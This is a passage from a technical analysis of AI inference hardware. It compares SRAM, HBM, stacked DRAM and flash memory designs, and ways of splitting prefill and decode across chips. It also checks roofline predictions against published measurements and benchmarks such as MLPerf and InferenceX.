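The buyer then works out how many chips it takes to reach this bandwidth and how many to hold the data, and needs the larger number.

*Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) lists the memory bandwidth, memory capacity and estimated power of several accelerators. A Rubin GPU has 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 288 GB of memory, and draws 1.8 kW. Raptor, an announced card from the chip company d-Matrix with DRAM stacked under the processor, has 100 TB/s and 32 GB, and draws 0.84 kW. A tray of eight Groq LP30s has 1,200 TB/s and 4 GB, and draws 3 kW.

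The table applies the formula to Llama 3 405B at 8 bits, for one user with a context of 131,072 tokens. The weights and cache take up 439 GB, and the waiting time is 0.57 ms under Davies and colleagues' assumptions for large systems.

| User speed (tokens/s) | Bandwidth needed (TB/s) | Rubin GPUs | Raptor cards | LP30 trays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 2 (4 kW) | 14 (12 kW) | 110 (330 kW) |
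| 500 | 306 | 16 (29 kW) | 14 (12 kW) | 110 (330 kW) |
| 1,000 | 1,013 | 53 (95 kW) | 14 (12 kW) | 110 (330 kW) |
| 1,500 | 4,403 | 230 (414 kW) | 45 (38 kW) | 110 (330 kW) |

Bandwidth determines the number of GPUs needed at all but the lowest speed, while capacity determines the number of LP30s needed at every speed. The LP30s need about 90 times as much power as the GPUs at 50 tokens per second, but less power at 1,500. Raptor does best at most speeds, but d-Matrix has not released it yet. Raptor's fast links join only eight cards, so delays may be longer in larger groups than the table assumes.

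The comparison changes with more users, because each one needs another 33.8 GB cache of this length. Storing that cache takes 0.2 kW of Rubin GPUs, 0.9 kW of Raptor cards or 25 kW of LP30 trays.

### LIMINAL's five designs

Davies and colleagues used their LIMINAL model to compare five hypothetical designs. Four have a single 800 mm² processor die, and the fifth is a wafer with 25 dies. The last two columns give results calculated with their equations for a single user, with 128 chips for each DRAM design. The SRAM chips work in groups of 128, and the groups or wafers form a pipeline long enough to hold the model.

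| Design | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | Capacity | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | Llama 3 70B, 4K context (tokens/s) | Llama 3 405B, 128K context (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 | 2.25 | 96 GB | 563 | 2,010 | 700 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 2.25 | 192 GB | 125 | 2,560 | 1,320 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 | 2.25 | 36 GB | 75 | 2,640 | 1,470 |
| SRAM only | 117 | 1.13 | 512 MB | 10 | 2,740 | 1,680 |
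| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 | 28.13 | 11 GB | 13 | 4,460 | 1,990 |

An SRAM-only chip has 29 times the bandwidth of an HBM3e chip, but it runs the 70B model only 1.4 times as fast, because both systems spend 0.36 ms per token waiting. The wafer is faster than the SRAM-only chips mainly because it synchronises in 0.8 µs instead of 1.5 µs. Davies and colleagues put its gain in user speed at 1.6 times, which matches its lead over those chips in the table.

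The paper is inconsistent about long contexts. Its text states that neither SRAM design can serve a 128K context, even for a small model, but its summary gives 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second at that length for stacked DRAM, SRAM-only and wafer-scale designs. SRAM chips can hold a context that long if the system has enough of them.

Davies and colleagues find SRAM designs nearly ten times less efficient than the others at low user speeds, because SRAM has room for few users. By their equations, 256 SRAM chips running Llama 3 70B with 4K contexts have room for about 90 users. The chips generate about 220,000 tokens per second in total and draw 214 kW, or roughly 1 token per second per watt. The 128 HBM3e chips have room for thousands of users and generate about 7 tokens per second per watt, if the HBM takes 100 watts per chip. With HBM4 the figure is about 11. But the HBM3e system reaches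 7 only when each user gets 42 tokens per second. When each user gets 1,913 tokens per second, its efficiency falls to about 0.5, half that of the SRAM chips, which give each user about 2,460 tokens per second.

These comparisons use a simple power model that assumes 1 watt per square millimetre of processor, adds 300 watts per server and an estimate for DRAM, and leaves out the energy used for communication between chips. This omission favours SRAM systems, which have more chips. The resulting 800 watts per die may count against them, since Hadidi's estimate for an LP30 tray works out to 375 watts per chip. The authors all worked at NVIDIA, whose main AI chips used HBM when the paper appeared in 2025. They conclude that DRAM is the most attractive option for serving many kinds of model and user on one system.

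### Are SRAM-only chips enough?

Ma and Patterson of Google argued in January 2026 that SRAM-only designs are insufficient. By their account, Groq and Cerebras chose SRAM when models could plausibly fit in it, but language models soon outgrew it, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

The capacity figures support Ma and Patterson. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fills four LPX racks or twelve Cerebras wafers, not counting caches. But they don't compare the speed or cost of SRAM and HBM systems. The added DRAM also isn't proof that SRAM is too small for decode, because a system can store idle models and caches in DRAM without reading it for every token. Google sells access to its own HBM-based TPUs, so its researchers aren't neutral either.

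The evidence on the other side is mostly commercial. NVIDIA made a $20 billion deal with Groq. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers for the LPX rack, which is in full production. Cerebras lists OpenAI among its significant customers in a joint press release with AMD.

These deals show that large buyers will pay for high speed per user, but not that SRAM is cheap per token or enough on its own. NVIDIA sells the LPX rack as a companion to its Rubin GPUs, and Cerebras plans to install AMD GPUs next to its wafers. The best independent measurement, 3,431 tokens per second, is for a model with 31 billion weights. NVIDIA's result for a model with 2 trillion weights is a projection for Rubin and LPX together. SRAM-only systems have thus demonstrated high speed on small models, but for very large models with long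 contexts, even their makers now add HBM.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

The simplest mixed system divides each request by phase:

1. GPUs process the prompt and build its KV cache.
2. The GPUs send the cache to the decode chips, once per request.
3. The decode chips generate the answer, using the cache and their own copy of the weights.

Prefill is compute-bound, so SRAM's high bandwidth barely speeds it up. A Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has 1,260 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, four times as much as an LPX rack. Running prefill on the GPUs and decode on the SRAM chips requires sending the KV cache between them, which takes 143 ms in the earlier Cerebras example and delays only the first token. The SRAM still has to hold all the weights and caches, so this split reduces the arithmetic the SRAM chips do but barely reduces the memory they need.

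AMD and Cerebras announced a system of this kind in July 2026, with AMD's Helios racks handling prefill and Cerebras wafers handling decode. Cerebras expected to offer the service in the second half of the year. Techzine describes a similar pairing of Amazon's Trainium chips with Cerebras wafers. NVIDIA had planned to use a specialised chip for prefill instead of decode. Its Rubin CPX, with cheaper GDDR7 memory, would have worked alongside ordinary Rubin GPUs handling decode, but NVIDIA cancelled it, according to Tom's Hardware.

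AMD (2026) advertises up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the companies' own modelling of a trillion-weight Kimi model, and the baseline is a system with only Cerebras wafers, not GPUs. If the fivefold gain came entirely from moving prefill off the wafers, prefill must have used at least 80% of their energy before. This is possible, since prefill takes 38–85% of the power in Hadidi's modelled systems when none of the prompt is cached. Agents that reuse most of a cached prompt would gain less. The companies have disclosed no prices and no production results, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*.

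### Attention on one chip, the other layers on another

A system can also divide decode itself. Feed-forward weights have a fixed size and all users share them, while the caches grow with every user and every token. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) finds a mismatch between attention and feed-forward layers in prefill too, and proposes four separate groups of chips. In NVIDIA's version for decode, Rubin GPUs hold the caches and LPX racks hold the feed-forward weights. In each layer:

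1. The GPUs compute attention for the new token and send the result to the LPX racks.
2. The LP30s that hold the token's experts process it.
3. The LPX racks send the output back, and the GPUs start the next layer.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why this can help. At 8 bits, its attention has an intensity of 484 FLOP per byte, while its expert weights have an intensity of about 8 FLOP per byte at a batch size of 128.

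| Part of decode | FLOP per byte | Limit for a Rubin rack (PFLOP/s) | Limit for an LPX rack (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 484 | 669 | 315 |
| Experts, batch of 128 | 8 | 11 | 315 |

The Rubin rack is twice as fast at attention, even though the LPX rack has 29 times its bandwidth. The LPX rack is almost 30 times as fast for the experts. Capacity is another reason to run attention on the Rubin rack and the experts on the LPX rack. The caches of 128 users with 131,072 tokens each take up 589 GB, which would fill almost five LPX racks but only 3% of the Rubin rack's 20.7 TB.

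This split requires far more exchanges than a split by phase. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each needs one crossing out and one back, so Hadidi counts 116 crossings per token. If each crossing carries one copy of the token's 7,168 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, the traffic is 1.25 MB per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, that is only 1.25 GB/s per user, so delay matters more than bandwidth.

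A Rubin rack takes 0.47 ms to read the experts that the batch of 128 uses, while the six LPX racks needed to hold them take less than 3 µs. The saving works out to 4 µs for each of the 116 crossings. The split therefore speeds up token generation only if a crossing takes less than 4 µs longer than the exchange between GPUs that it replaces. Hadidi assumes about 4 µs per hop between racks and 0.5 to 2 µs per hop within a rack, which leaves a modest gain.

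Each side would also sit idle while the other works. To prevent this, software divides the users into *M* groups that take turns. Hadidi's formula for identical layers with a dedicated link is

**time per layer = max(M × longest step, attention + sending + feed-forward + returning)**

Suppose attention takes 10 µs per group, the feed-forward part 5 µs and each of the two transfers 4 µs. With one or two groups, a layer takes 23 µs. With three it takes 30 µs, because attention keeps the GPUs continuously busy. Going from one group to three raises throughput 2.3-fold, but each user's tokens take 30% longer.

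NVIDIA also offers combining the racks by running a small drafting model on the LPX rack and having the GPUs check its proposals. Only the drafted tokens cross the link, and each rack keeps its own model's cache. This avoids the per-layer delay, but the GPUs must still read the large model's weights.

### Does the second split pay?

NVIDIA claims that Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its earlier GB200 racks. The claim applies to models with a trillion weights, contexts of 400,000 tokens and a user speed of 400 tokens per second. Part of the gain comes from the newer GPUs. Such ratios can also become very large near the older system's top speed, where it can serve only a few users at a time.

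Hadidi's results are much less favourable. His model, SiliconForge, compares systems that separate only prefill from decode with systems that also separate attention from the feed-forward layers. Both have 128 kW, and chips and batch sizes can be chosen separately for each. In the main comparisons, each user gets at least 20 tokens per second with a 32K context. Adding the second split to systems with one type of chip changed throughput per kilowatt by between −10.4% and +8.1%, and allowing different chips for each role made little difference. Hadidi treats differences below 9% as too small to interpret. The largest gain came from having room for one more copy of the prefill system, not from more efficient decode.

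A similar effect may explain some measured gains. FastAFD, an implementation of the second split, generated 1.35 to 1.45 times as many tokens per GPU as a well-tuned ordinary system. In Hadidi's model, the ratio is 0.94 when both designs can rearrange the same number of GPUs.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Hadidi's strictest speed requirement is 100 tokens per second, a quarter of the speed in NVIDIA's claim. SRAM chips also could not win his main comparisons, because holding the feed-forward weights exceeded the power limit. DeepSeek-V3's experts alone would fill 164 LP30 trays, which together draw about 490 kW. Hadidi worked at d-Matrix and another chip company while writing the paper. No published measurement compares the two splits across the kinds of chip he studied.

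His model also suggests that buyers should avoid assigning chips permanently to one role. When the model, context or objective changed and the operator could adjust only the batch size, throughput fell a median of 36% short of the best design's. Dividing the same chips differently reduced the loss to 9%.

### DRAM stacked with the processor

Stacked DRAM connects to the processor through its whole surface instead of its edge. On a roofline plot, this raises the slanted line and lowers the ridge point. Raptor's figures give a ridge point of 100 FLOP per byte, compared with 911 for Rubin at 8 bits. Raptor can read its entire memory in 0.32 ms, while Rubin takes 15 ms.

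*Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) quotes a d-Matrix engineer who claims that the chip's stacked DRAM has ten times the bandwidth and energy efficiency of HBM. The chip is expected in 2027. In Hadidi's figures, a Raptor card has 5 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU and 11 times the bandwidth per watt, but a ninth of the memory capacity.

Some models can't use all of that bandwidth. Llama 3 405B's attention, with 32 FLOP per byte, stays memory-bound on Raptor and runs 5 times as fast as on Rubin. DeepSeek-V3's attention needs 484 FLOP per byte, which makes it compute-bound on Raptor. The card can process the model's cache at only 10 PFLOP/s ÷ 484 ≈ 21 TB/s, barely more than the 19.2 TB/s at which Rubin reads it.

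More arithmetic would help, but it produces heat, and a stack has less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock rate and voltage, which suits the low intensity of most decode work. They also describe a simpler version that puts the processor in the bottom die of an HBM stack. This keeps HBM's bandwidth and cuts power by a factor of two to three.

Chipmakers can go further and put arithmetic units on the memory dies. Ma and Patterson consider this impractical for data centres, because software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Putting the arithmetic units on separate dies allows pieces of 16 to 32 GB.

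Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* promotes the company's own design for computing where the data is stored. It argues that only the results then have to move to the main processor, which raises the arithmetic intensity at that boundary. The arithmetic units still have to read every weight and cached number, so predicting performance requires a second roofline based on the memory's internal bandwidth. Qualcomm rates its design best for attention, SRAM best for feed-forward layers with small batches, and HBM best for general-purpose use, but gives no measurements.

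### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks dies of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson give rough figures for one stack of each:

| | HBM4 | HBF |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | under 80 W |
| Read latency | 10–100 ns | thousands of ns |
| Data per read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
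| Write endurance | high | low |

On these figures, replacing HBM with HBF leaves the roofline unchanged and provides about ten times the capacity, but HBF's higher latency makes that roofline harder to reach. By Little's law, a 5 µs latency requires 8.2 MB, or 2,000 reads, in flight per stack, compared with 164 kB for HBM at 100 ns. Software can request a dense model's weights well in advance, but a mixture-of-experts model selects the experts for each layer only when computation reaches that layer. Waiting 5 µs in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers would add 0.29 ms per token.

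Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights and documents that rarely change. The KV cache, which grows with every token, has to stay in DRAM.

The draft specification has three grades, with read bandwidths of 0.384, 1.536 and 3.072 TB/s per stack. Tom's Hardware reports that OXMIQ, a GPU design company, compared three versions of a 72-GPU rack with the same cost and power, running the trillion-weight model Kimi-K2 at 4 bits.

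| Memory | Capacity (TB) | Total bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 20.7 | 1,584 |
| HBF only | 294.9 | 922 |
| Both | 89.3 | 279–1,418, depending on the workload |

The rack can run 72 copies of the model with HBF, one per GPU, but only nine with HBM, because OXMIQ uses eight GPUs for each HBM copy. However, each HBM copy has 176 TB/s of bandwidth and each HBF copy only 13 TB/s, so memory-bound decode for a single user could be almost 14 times as fast with HBM. The HBM rack also has 1.7 times the total bandwidth. HBF is therefore useful when the buyer would otherwise have to add GPUs for memory capacity, but it is a poor choice for workloads limited by bandwidth.

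### Matching the job to the design

The table assumes 8-bit weights or smaller and software that comes reasonably close to the roofline.

| Job | Limit that binds | Design that relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, or prefill of long new prompts | Peak FLOP/s | GPUs or TPUs with a high dense peak |
| Bulk generation at low user speed with short contexts | Capacity for a large batch, then peak FLOP/s | HBM |
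| Many users with long contexts and grouped-query attention | Bandwidth and capacity for the caches | HBM4, or stacked DRAM with enough cards |
| A few users at more than 1,000 tokens per second on a small model | Synchronisation delay | SRAM-only or wafer-scale chips with fast links |
| Long new prompts followed by very fast answers | Peak FLOP/s in prefill, delay and bandwidth in decode | GPUs for prefill and SRAM chips for decode |
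| Fast answers from a trillion-weight model with long contexts | Bandwidth for the experts and capacity for the caches | GPUs for attention and SRAM chips for the experts, or stacked DRAM |
| Many large models that each get few requests | Capacity for the weights | HBF for the weights and HBM for the caches |

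## Checking a prediction against measurements

The share of the roofline limit that a system reaches is the shortest time the roofline allows divided by the measured time. If the roofline allows a pass to take no less than 4.8 ms and the pass takes 6 ms, the system reaches 80% of the limit.

Measuring at several batch sizes or context lengths says more than a single share does, because the times often follow a simple pattern:

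**measured time ≈ fixed time + bytes moved ÷ effective bandwidth**

A long fixed time suggests delays such as starting work on the chip or waiting for other chips. If the effective bandwidth is low, either the software reads memory inefficiently or the byte count is too low for the data actually moved.

As a rough guide, a memory-bound program that reaches 80–90% of the advertised bandwidth has little left to gain. Below about 50%, something the formula leaves out usually takes up much of the time. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares speeds with the bandwidth and peak FLOP/s measured on each device, which separates the software's shortfall from the hardware's.

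### One user on four GPUs

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured single-user decode for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 16-bit weights. The tests covered four NVIDIA GPUs and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Each result is the median of 30 steps, measured after five warm-up steps. Of the 48 combinations, 44 gave results and four ran out of memory on the L4, the smallest GPU.

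The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B with a context of 2,048 tokens. The last column gives the median across all three models and all context lengths that ran.

| GPU | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Predicted minimum (ms) | Measured (ms) | Share of limit | Median share, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.17 | 63.15 | 81% | 69% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.78 | 24.58 | 72% | 52% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.54 | 24.24 | 31% | 28% |
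| H100 | 3,350 | 4.58 | 16.97 | 27% | 26% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was no faster than the L40S, despite having more than twice the bandwidth. Chen's time of 16.13 ms per token for Llama-3.1-8B on the H100 works out to 62 tokens per second. The limit in the earlier example, which is nearly the same case, was 209 tokens per second.

Chen suspected launch overhead. The host computer normally sends the GPU one kernel after another, and this model needs roughly 280 of them per token. A slow GPU is still running one kernel while the host prepares the next, but a fast GPU finishes before the next one is ready and sits idle. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, record the sequence once and replay it with a single command, without changing the kernels.

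Before the test, Chen set a speedup threshold of about 1.15. A smaller speedup on the H100, or a larger one on the L4, would have counted against the explanation. CUDA Graphs made the H100 1.259 times as fast on average over ten sessions and the L4 1.028 times as fast, so both results fit the explanation.

But launch overhead accounts for less than a third of the H100's gap. In those ten sessions, the average step took 14.83 ms without CUDA Graphs, which is 10.25 ms above the predicted minimum. CUDA Graphs removed 3.05 ms of that gap and left 7.2 ms. With them, the H100 still reached only 39% of its memory limit.

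A diagram in the paper shows launches taking 11.0 ms of the step and GPU work taking 3.8 ms. These figures can't be right, because the GPU needs at least 4.58 ms just to read the model, and if launches took 11.0 ms, CUDA Graphs would have saved far more than 3.05 ms.

Attention explains a little of the remaining gap. In a separate test with Llama's dimensions, the fastest attention kernel took 36 µs per layer, while reading that layer's cache at full bandwidth takes 2.5 µs. A similar excess in each of Qwen's 28 layers would add about 1 ms. Specialised attention software was slower, with FlashInfer taking 48 µs and FlashAttention-3 taking 79 µs.

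That leaves about 6 ms for the weight multiplications and the small kernels around them. Chen could not break this time down further because the cloud provider blocked the NVIDIA tool that measures each kernel's memory traffic. Part of the 6 ms may be the time each kernel takes to start and finish on the GPU. SemiAnalysis notes that CUDA Graphs do not eliminate this delay, and that memory latency has not improved between GPU generations, while bandwidth has grown two- to threefold each time.

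### Bytes that the prediction missed

The prediction also underestimates the effect of longer contexts. On the L4, doubling the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens hardly changes the predicted time, but the measured time rises by 8 to 13 ms.

| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Predicted increase (ms) | Measured increase (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 0.39 | 8.27 | 21 |
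| Mistral-7B | 4 | 0.89 | 13.25 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.89 | 13.06 | 15 |

Mistral's attention needs only 8.6 billion FLOP per token even at a context of 16,384 tokens, which takes less than 0.1 ms at the L4's peak of 121 TFLOP/s. This casts doubt on Chen's suggestion that attention arithmetic becomes significant on small GPUs.

Extra copies of the KV cache fit the numbers much better. The version of the Transformers library that Chen used normally copies the whole cache when it adds a token. It then makes a separate copy of the shared keys and values for every query head. With *g* query heads per key-value head, the memory traffic is

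**2 (adding a token) + 1 + g (making the copies) + g (attention) = 3 + 2g times the cache size**

This is 17 times the cache size for Qwen and 11 times for the other two models. At 80% of the L4's bandwidth, the predicted ratios become 21 and 14, close to the measured ones. The L4 was therefore still memory-bound at long contexts, and its share of the limit was low there mostly because the byte count was incomplete. On the H100 with 2,048 tokens, the copies would add only about 0.6 ms, so they explain little of the gap.

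### Four-bit weights without a fourfold gain

Storing weights at 4 bits should make a memory-bound model almost four times as fast. Chen tried three common methods for Qwen-2.5-7B on the L4, again with 2,048 tokens:

| Weights and software | Step time (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62.32 | 1.00× |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes NF4 | 59.36 | 1.05× |
| 4-bit, AWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.24 | 1.38× |
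| 4.25-bit, ExLlamaV2 | 17.36 | 3.59× |

Chen predicts a minimum time of 13.09 ms for 4-bit weights. ExLlamaV2 runs at 75% of the maximum speed this implies, or about 80% after counting the extra quarter of a bit per weight.

Chen's explanation is that the Marlin kernels were written for an older GPU generation, while ExLlamaV2 has kernels for the L4's generation. This is plausible, but ExLlamaV2 also replaces the rest of the software, including attention, so the test doesn't isolate the kernels. For bitsandbytes, Chen blames the separate step that expands the weights to 16 bits. That step can't be writing all the expanded weights to DRAM and reading them back, because that would take about 100 ms and the measured time is 59 ms.

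Bi and colleagues found that the gain also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. On laptops and other small devices, 4-bit weights helped most with short prompts and long answers. With long prompts and short answers, the three number formats they tested performed much more alike.

Chen also estimates that generating tokens costs about a sixth as much on the L4 with 4-bit weights as on the H100. The H100 in that comparison uses 16-bit weights and serves one user, so the estimate is a poor guide to how the L4 compares with an efficiently used H100.

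### LIMINAL's own validation

Davies and colleagues checked their model, LIMINAL, against one operation on an H100, which multiplied a vector by a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix. LIMINAL predicted that the operation would take 146 µs, but it took 736 µs. The prediction would be 160 µs with decimal terabytes, so the operation reached 22% of the memory bandwidth limit.

They attribute the gap to kernel launches and poor prefetching, and report that only half of the memory accesses hit the L2 cache. By Erdil's estimate, launching one kernel takes about 4 µs, which can explain very little of a gap of almost 600 µs. Most of the delay must have come from how the kernel read memory. Chen's complete decode steps on an H100, with hundreds of kernels each, reached 31–39% of the limit, so the 736 µs probably reflects an unusually slow kernel more than a general property of the GPU.

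Davies and colleagues also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulator of an unnamed commercial chip, using 4-bit numbers and contexts of 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Batch size | LIMINAL (tokens/s) | Simulator (tokens/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 16 | 1,053 | 463 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16 | 495 | 283 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 537 | 342 | 1.6 |

The differences in time per token are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1 ms, or 12 to 17 µs per layer. Adding 15 µs per layer to LIMINAL's times would bring all three predictions within 10% of the simulator's. Dividing all three predicted speeds by 1.85 instead would leave an error of 23% for the 70B model. This suggests that LIMINAL mainly underestimates fixed delays, though three results are too few to be sure. The simulator is also a model, so this comparison can't show how fast the real chip runs.

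Careful tuning can bring a system closer to its limits. LMSYS (2026) describes single-user decode on four Blackwell GPUs, where engineers had reduced each step to three CUDA graphs. The remaining time went mainly to reading the weights and launching work.

### Large batches can still be memory-bound

Individual kernels can come very close to the memory limit when they have enough data to read. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, used NVIDIA's hardware counters to study decode with Mistral-7B on a 64 GB version of the H100 with 1.62 TB/s of bandwidth. They measured the attention kernel in the last decode step:

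| Requests | Tokens per request | FLOP per byte | TFLOP/s | Share of DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 3.95 | 1.79 | 28% |
| 34 | 512 | 3.87 | 4.25 | 68% |
| 258 | 512 | 3.96 | 5.89 | 92% |
| 4 | 16,640 | 3.97 | 5.61 | 87% |

Mistral-7B has four query heads per key-value head, so the formula 2*g* ÷ *w* predicts an intensity of 4 FLOP per byte at 16 bits. The measurements confirm this value, and also that it barely changes with batch size or context length. The roofline limits throughput to 6.4 TFLOP/s at that intensity, and the largest batch came within 8% of that limit.

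The share in the first row is low because each layer reads only 8.4 MB of cache. Reading that much would take 5 µs at full bandwidth, so even a few microseconds of start-up time lower the share noticeably. This H100 has less than half the bandwidth of the standard H100, which makes a high share easier to reach.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the batch size from 1 to 256 increased the throughput of OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, a 34-fold gain from 256 times as many requests. Performance counters showed heavy DRAM reads and little arithmetic, with attention kernels stalled on memory for more than half of their cycles. This suggests that throughput levels off at large batch sizes because of limited memory bandwidth, rather than limited compute as other researchers had assumed.

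Memory was not always busy, however. When Recasens and colleagues ran several copies of a model on the same GPU, one copy could read memory while another was doing something else. Throughput was 34% higher for OPT-1.3B and 7% higher for OPT-2.7B than with a single copy using all the available memory.

Mixture-of-experts models also stay memory-bound as the batch grows. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) reports measurements of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on an H100. The matrix units were active less than 16% of the time until each expert had enough tokens to process. At a batch size of 32, the attention kernels and the experts took most of the decode time, while the ordinary weight multiplications took less than 5%.

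Adding a few measured constants to the formulas makes predictions much more accurate. SLIM, the model in the 2026 study, includes an efficiency factor for prefill, another for decode and a fixed overhead per token. Recasens and colleagues fitted these constants to a small set of measurements, then predicted throughput for larger models and longer outputs with an average error of 17.6%.

### MLPerf and InferenceX

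Public benchmarks test complete systems, so their results include the effects of software, networks and scheduling. MLPerf is a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. Companies run specified models on their own systems and submit the results, and the benchmarks are open-source and peer-reviewed, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start. The server scenario sends requests at random times and limits the response time, and the interactive scenario has tighter limits. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest results NVIDIA lists for the April 2026 round are 2.49 million tokens per second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive scenario.

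Companies choose which tests to enter and how large a system to use, so The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls the April results from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel only partly comparable.

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which measures a system as the number of simultaneous requests increases and plots throughput against speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* advises caution in inferring limits from the curve's shape. At low concurrency, either kernel launches or bandwidth may be the bottleneck, and larger batches can approach the compute limit.

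Software can greatly change the measured results while the roofline stays the same. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the throughput of its GB300 rack by up to 2.7 times between two rounds. In InferenceX, an update to the serving software SGLang raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput on the same 16 B200 GPUs from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU.

A newer MLCommons benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, uses coding and office tasks in which an AI agent works through many turns. The median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA (2026) published November results for GB300 and Vera Rubin running the model Kimi K3 at a minimum user speed of 50 tokens per second. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one.

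| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| User speed (tokens/s) | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| System throughput (tokens/s) | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Throughput per GPU (tokens/s) | 46 | 1,294 |
| Power (kW) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Throughput per kW (tokens/s) | 37 | 410 |

Vera Rubin delivered 28 times the GB300 system's throughput per GPU and 11 times its throughput per kilowatt. Its GPUs have only 2.4 times the bandwidth of a GB300's, so bandwidth can't explain the result directly. The main difference is that the GB300 system handled one request per GPU at this speed and Vera Rubin handled 32, so Vera Rubin could share each reading of the weights among far more users.

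When both systems handle the same number of simultaneous requests, NVIDIA says Vera Rubin is three to five times as fast for each user, which is much closer to the ratio of the bandwidths. In the September round of the older MLPerf Inference benchmark, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that 72 Vera Rubin GPUs were 95% faster than GB300. The same two generations can thus differ by a factor of 2 or 28, depending on the task, the software and the speed required for each user.

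Memory capacity can also affect benchmark results. GB300 and GB200 GPUs have the same memory bandwidth, but in InferenceX the GB300 rack reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to the GB300's larger memory, which allowed a way of dividing the model that did not fit on the GB200.

### Finding the cause of a gap

The measuring tool can change the result. Chen's profiler, a tool that records how long each kernel takes, increased the H100's step time from 16.97 to 54.38 ms but slowed the L4 by only 1%. A profile can show which kernels run and in what order, but the total time should come from a run without the profiler.

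Repeated runs also matter because step times can vary widely between sessions. Three H100 sessions without CUDA Graphs took 14.9, 27.3 and 16.0 ms per step. An early draft of Chen's paper reported a speedup of 1.72 from a single session with an unusually slow baseline. Measurements from ten sessions later gave a speedup of 1.259.

The tests in the table each change or record one thing, so that the response points to a cause.

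| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is idle between kernels, and a GPU with faster memory is hardly any faster | Launch overhead | Replay the step with CUDA Graphs |
| A kernel uses little bandwidth on small inputs and much more on large ones | Too little data in flight | Run the kernel alone with larger batches or contexts |
| The step takes about as long as its arithmetic and memory times added together | Poor overlap | Lower the processor and memory clocks one at a time; with good overlap, only one of them should matter much |
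| The gap grows steadily with context length or batch size | Wrong byte count | Compare the calculated bytes with the GPU's DRAM counters |
| In a mixture-of-experts model, some chips finish each layer late | Uneven expert load | Count the tokens per expert, then repeat the run with tokens assigned evenly |
| Adding chips brings little or no gain in user speed | Network waiting | Time the exchanges separately, or skip them in a test run whose output doesn't matter |
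| Speed falls after the first minutes, especially in prefill | Heat or power limits | Record clock rate, temperature and power, then repeat at a lower fixed clock |
| DRAM use is around 90% and the matrix units are mostly idle | The kernel is at its memory limit | Store the weights or cache in fewer bits; the time should fall almost in proportion |

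## Choosing hardware figures for forecasts of AI capacity

Forecasters usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which lets them add up different chips. One H100-equivalent is the peak FLOP/s of one H100, so a chip with twice the peak counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Shipments rose by about 65% from the quarter before, but their combined compute doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

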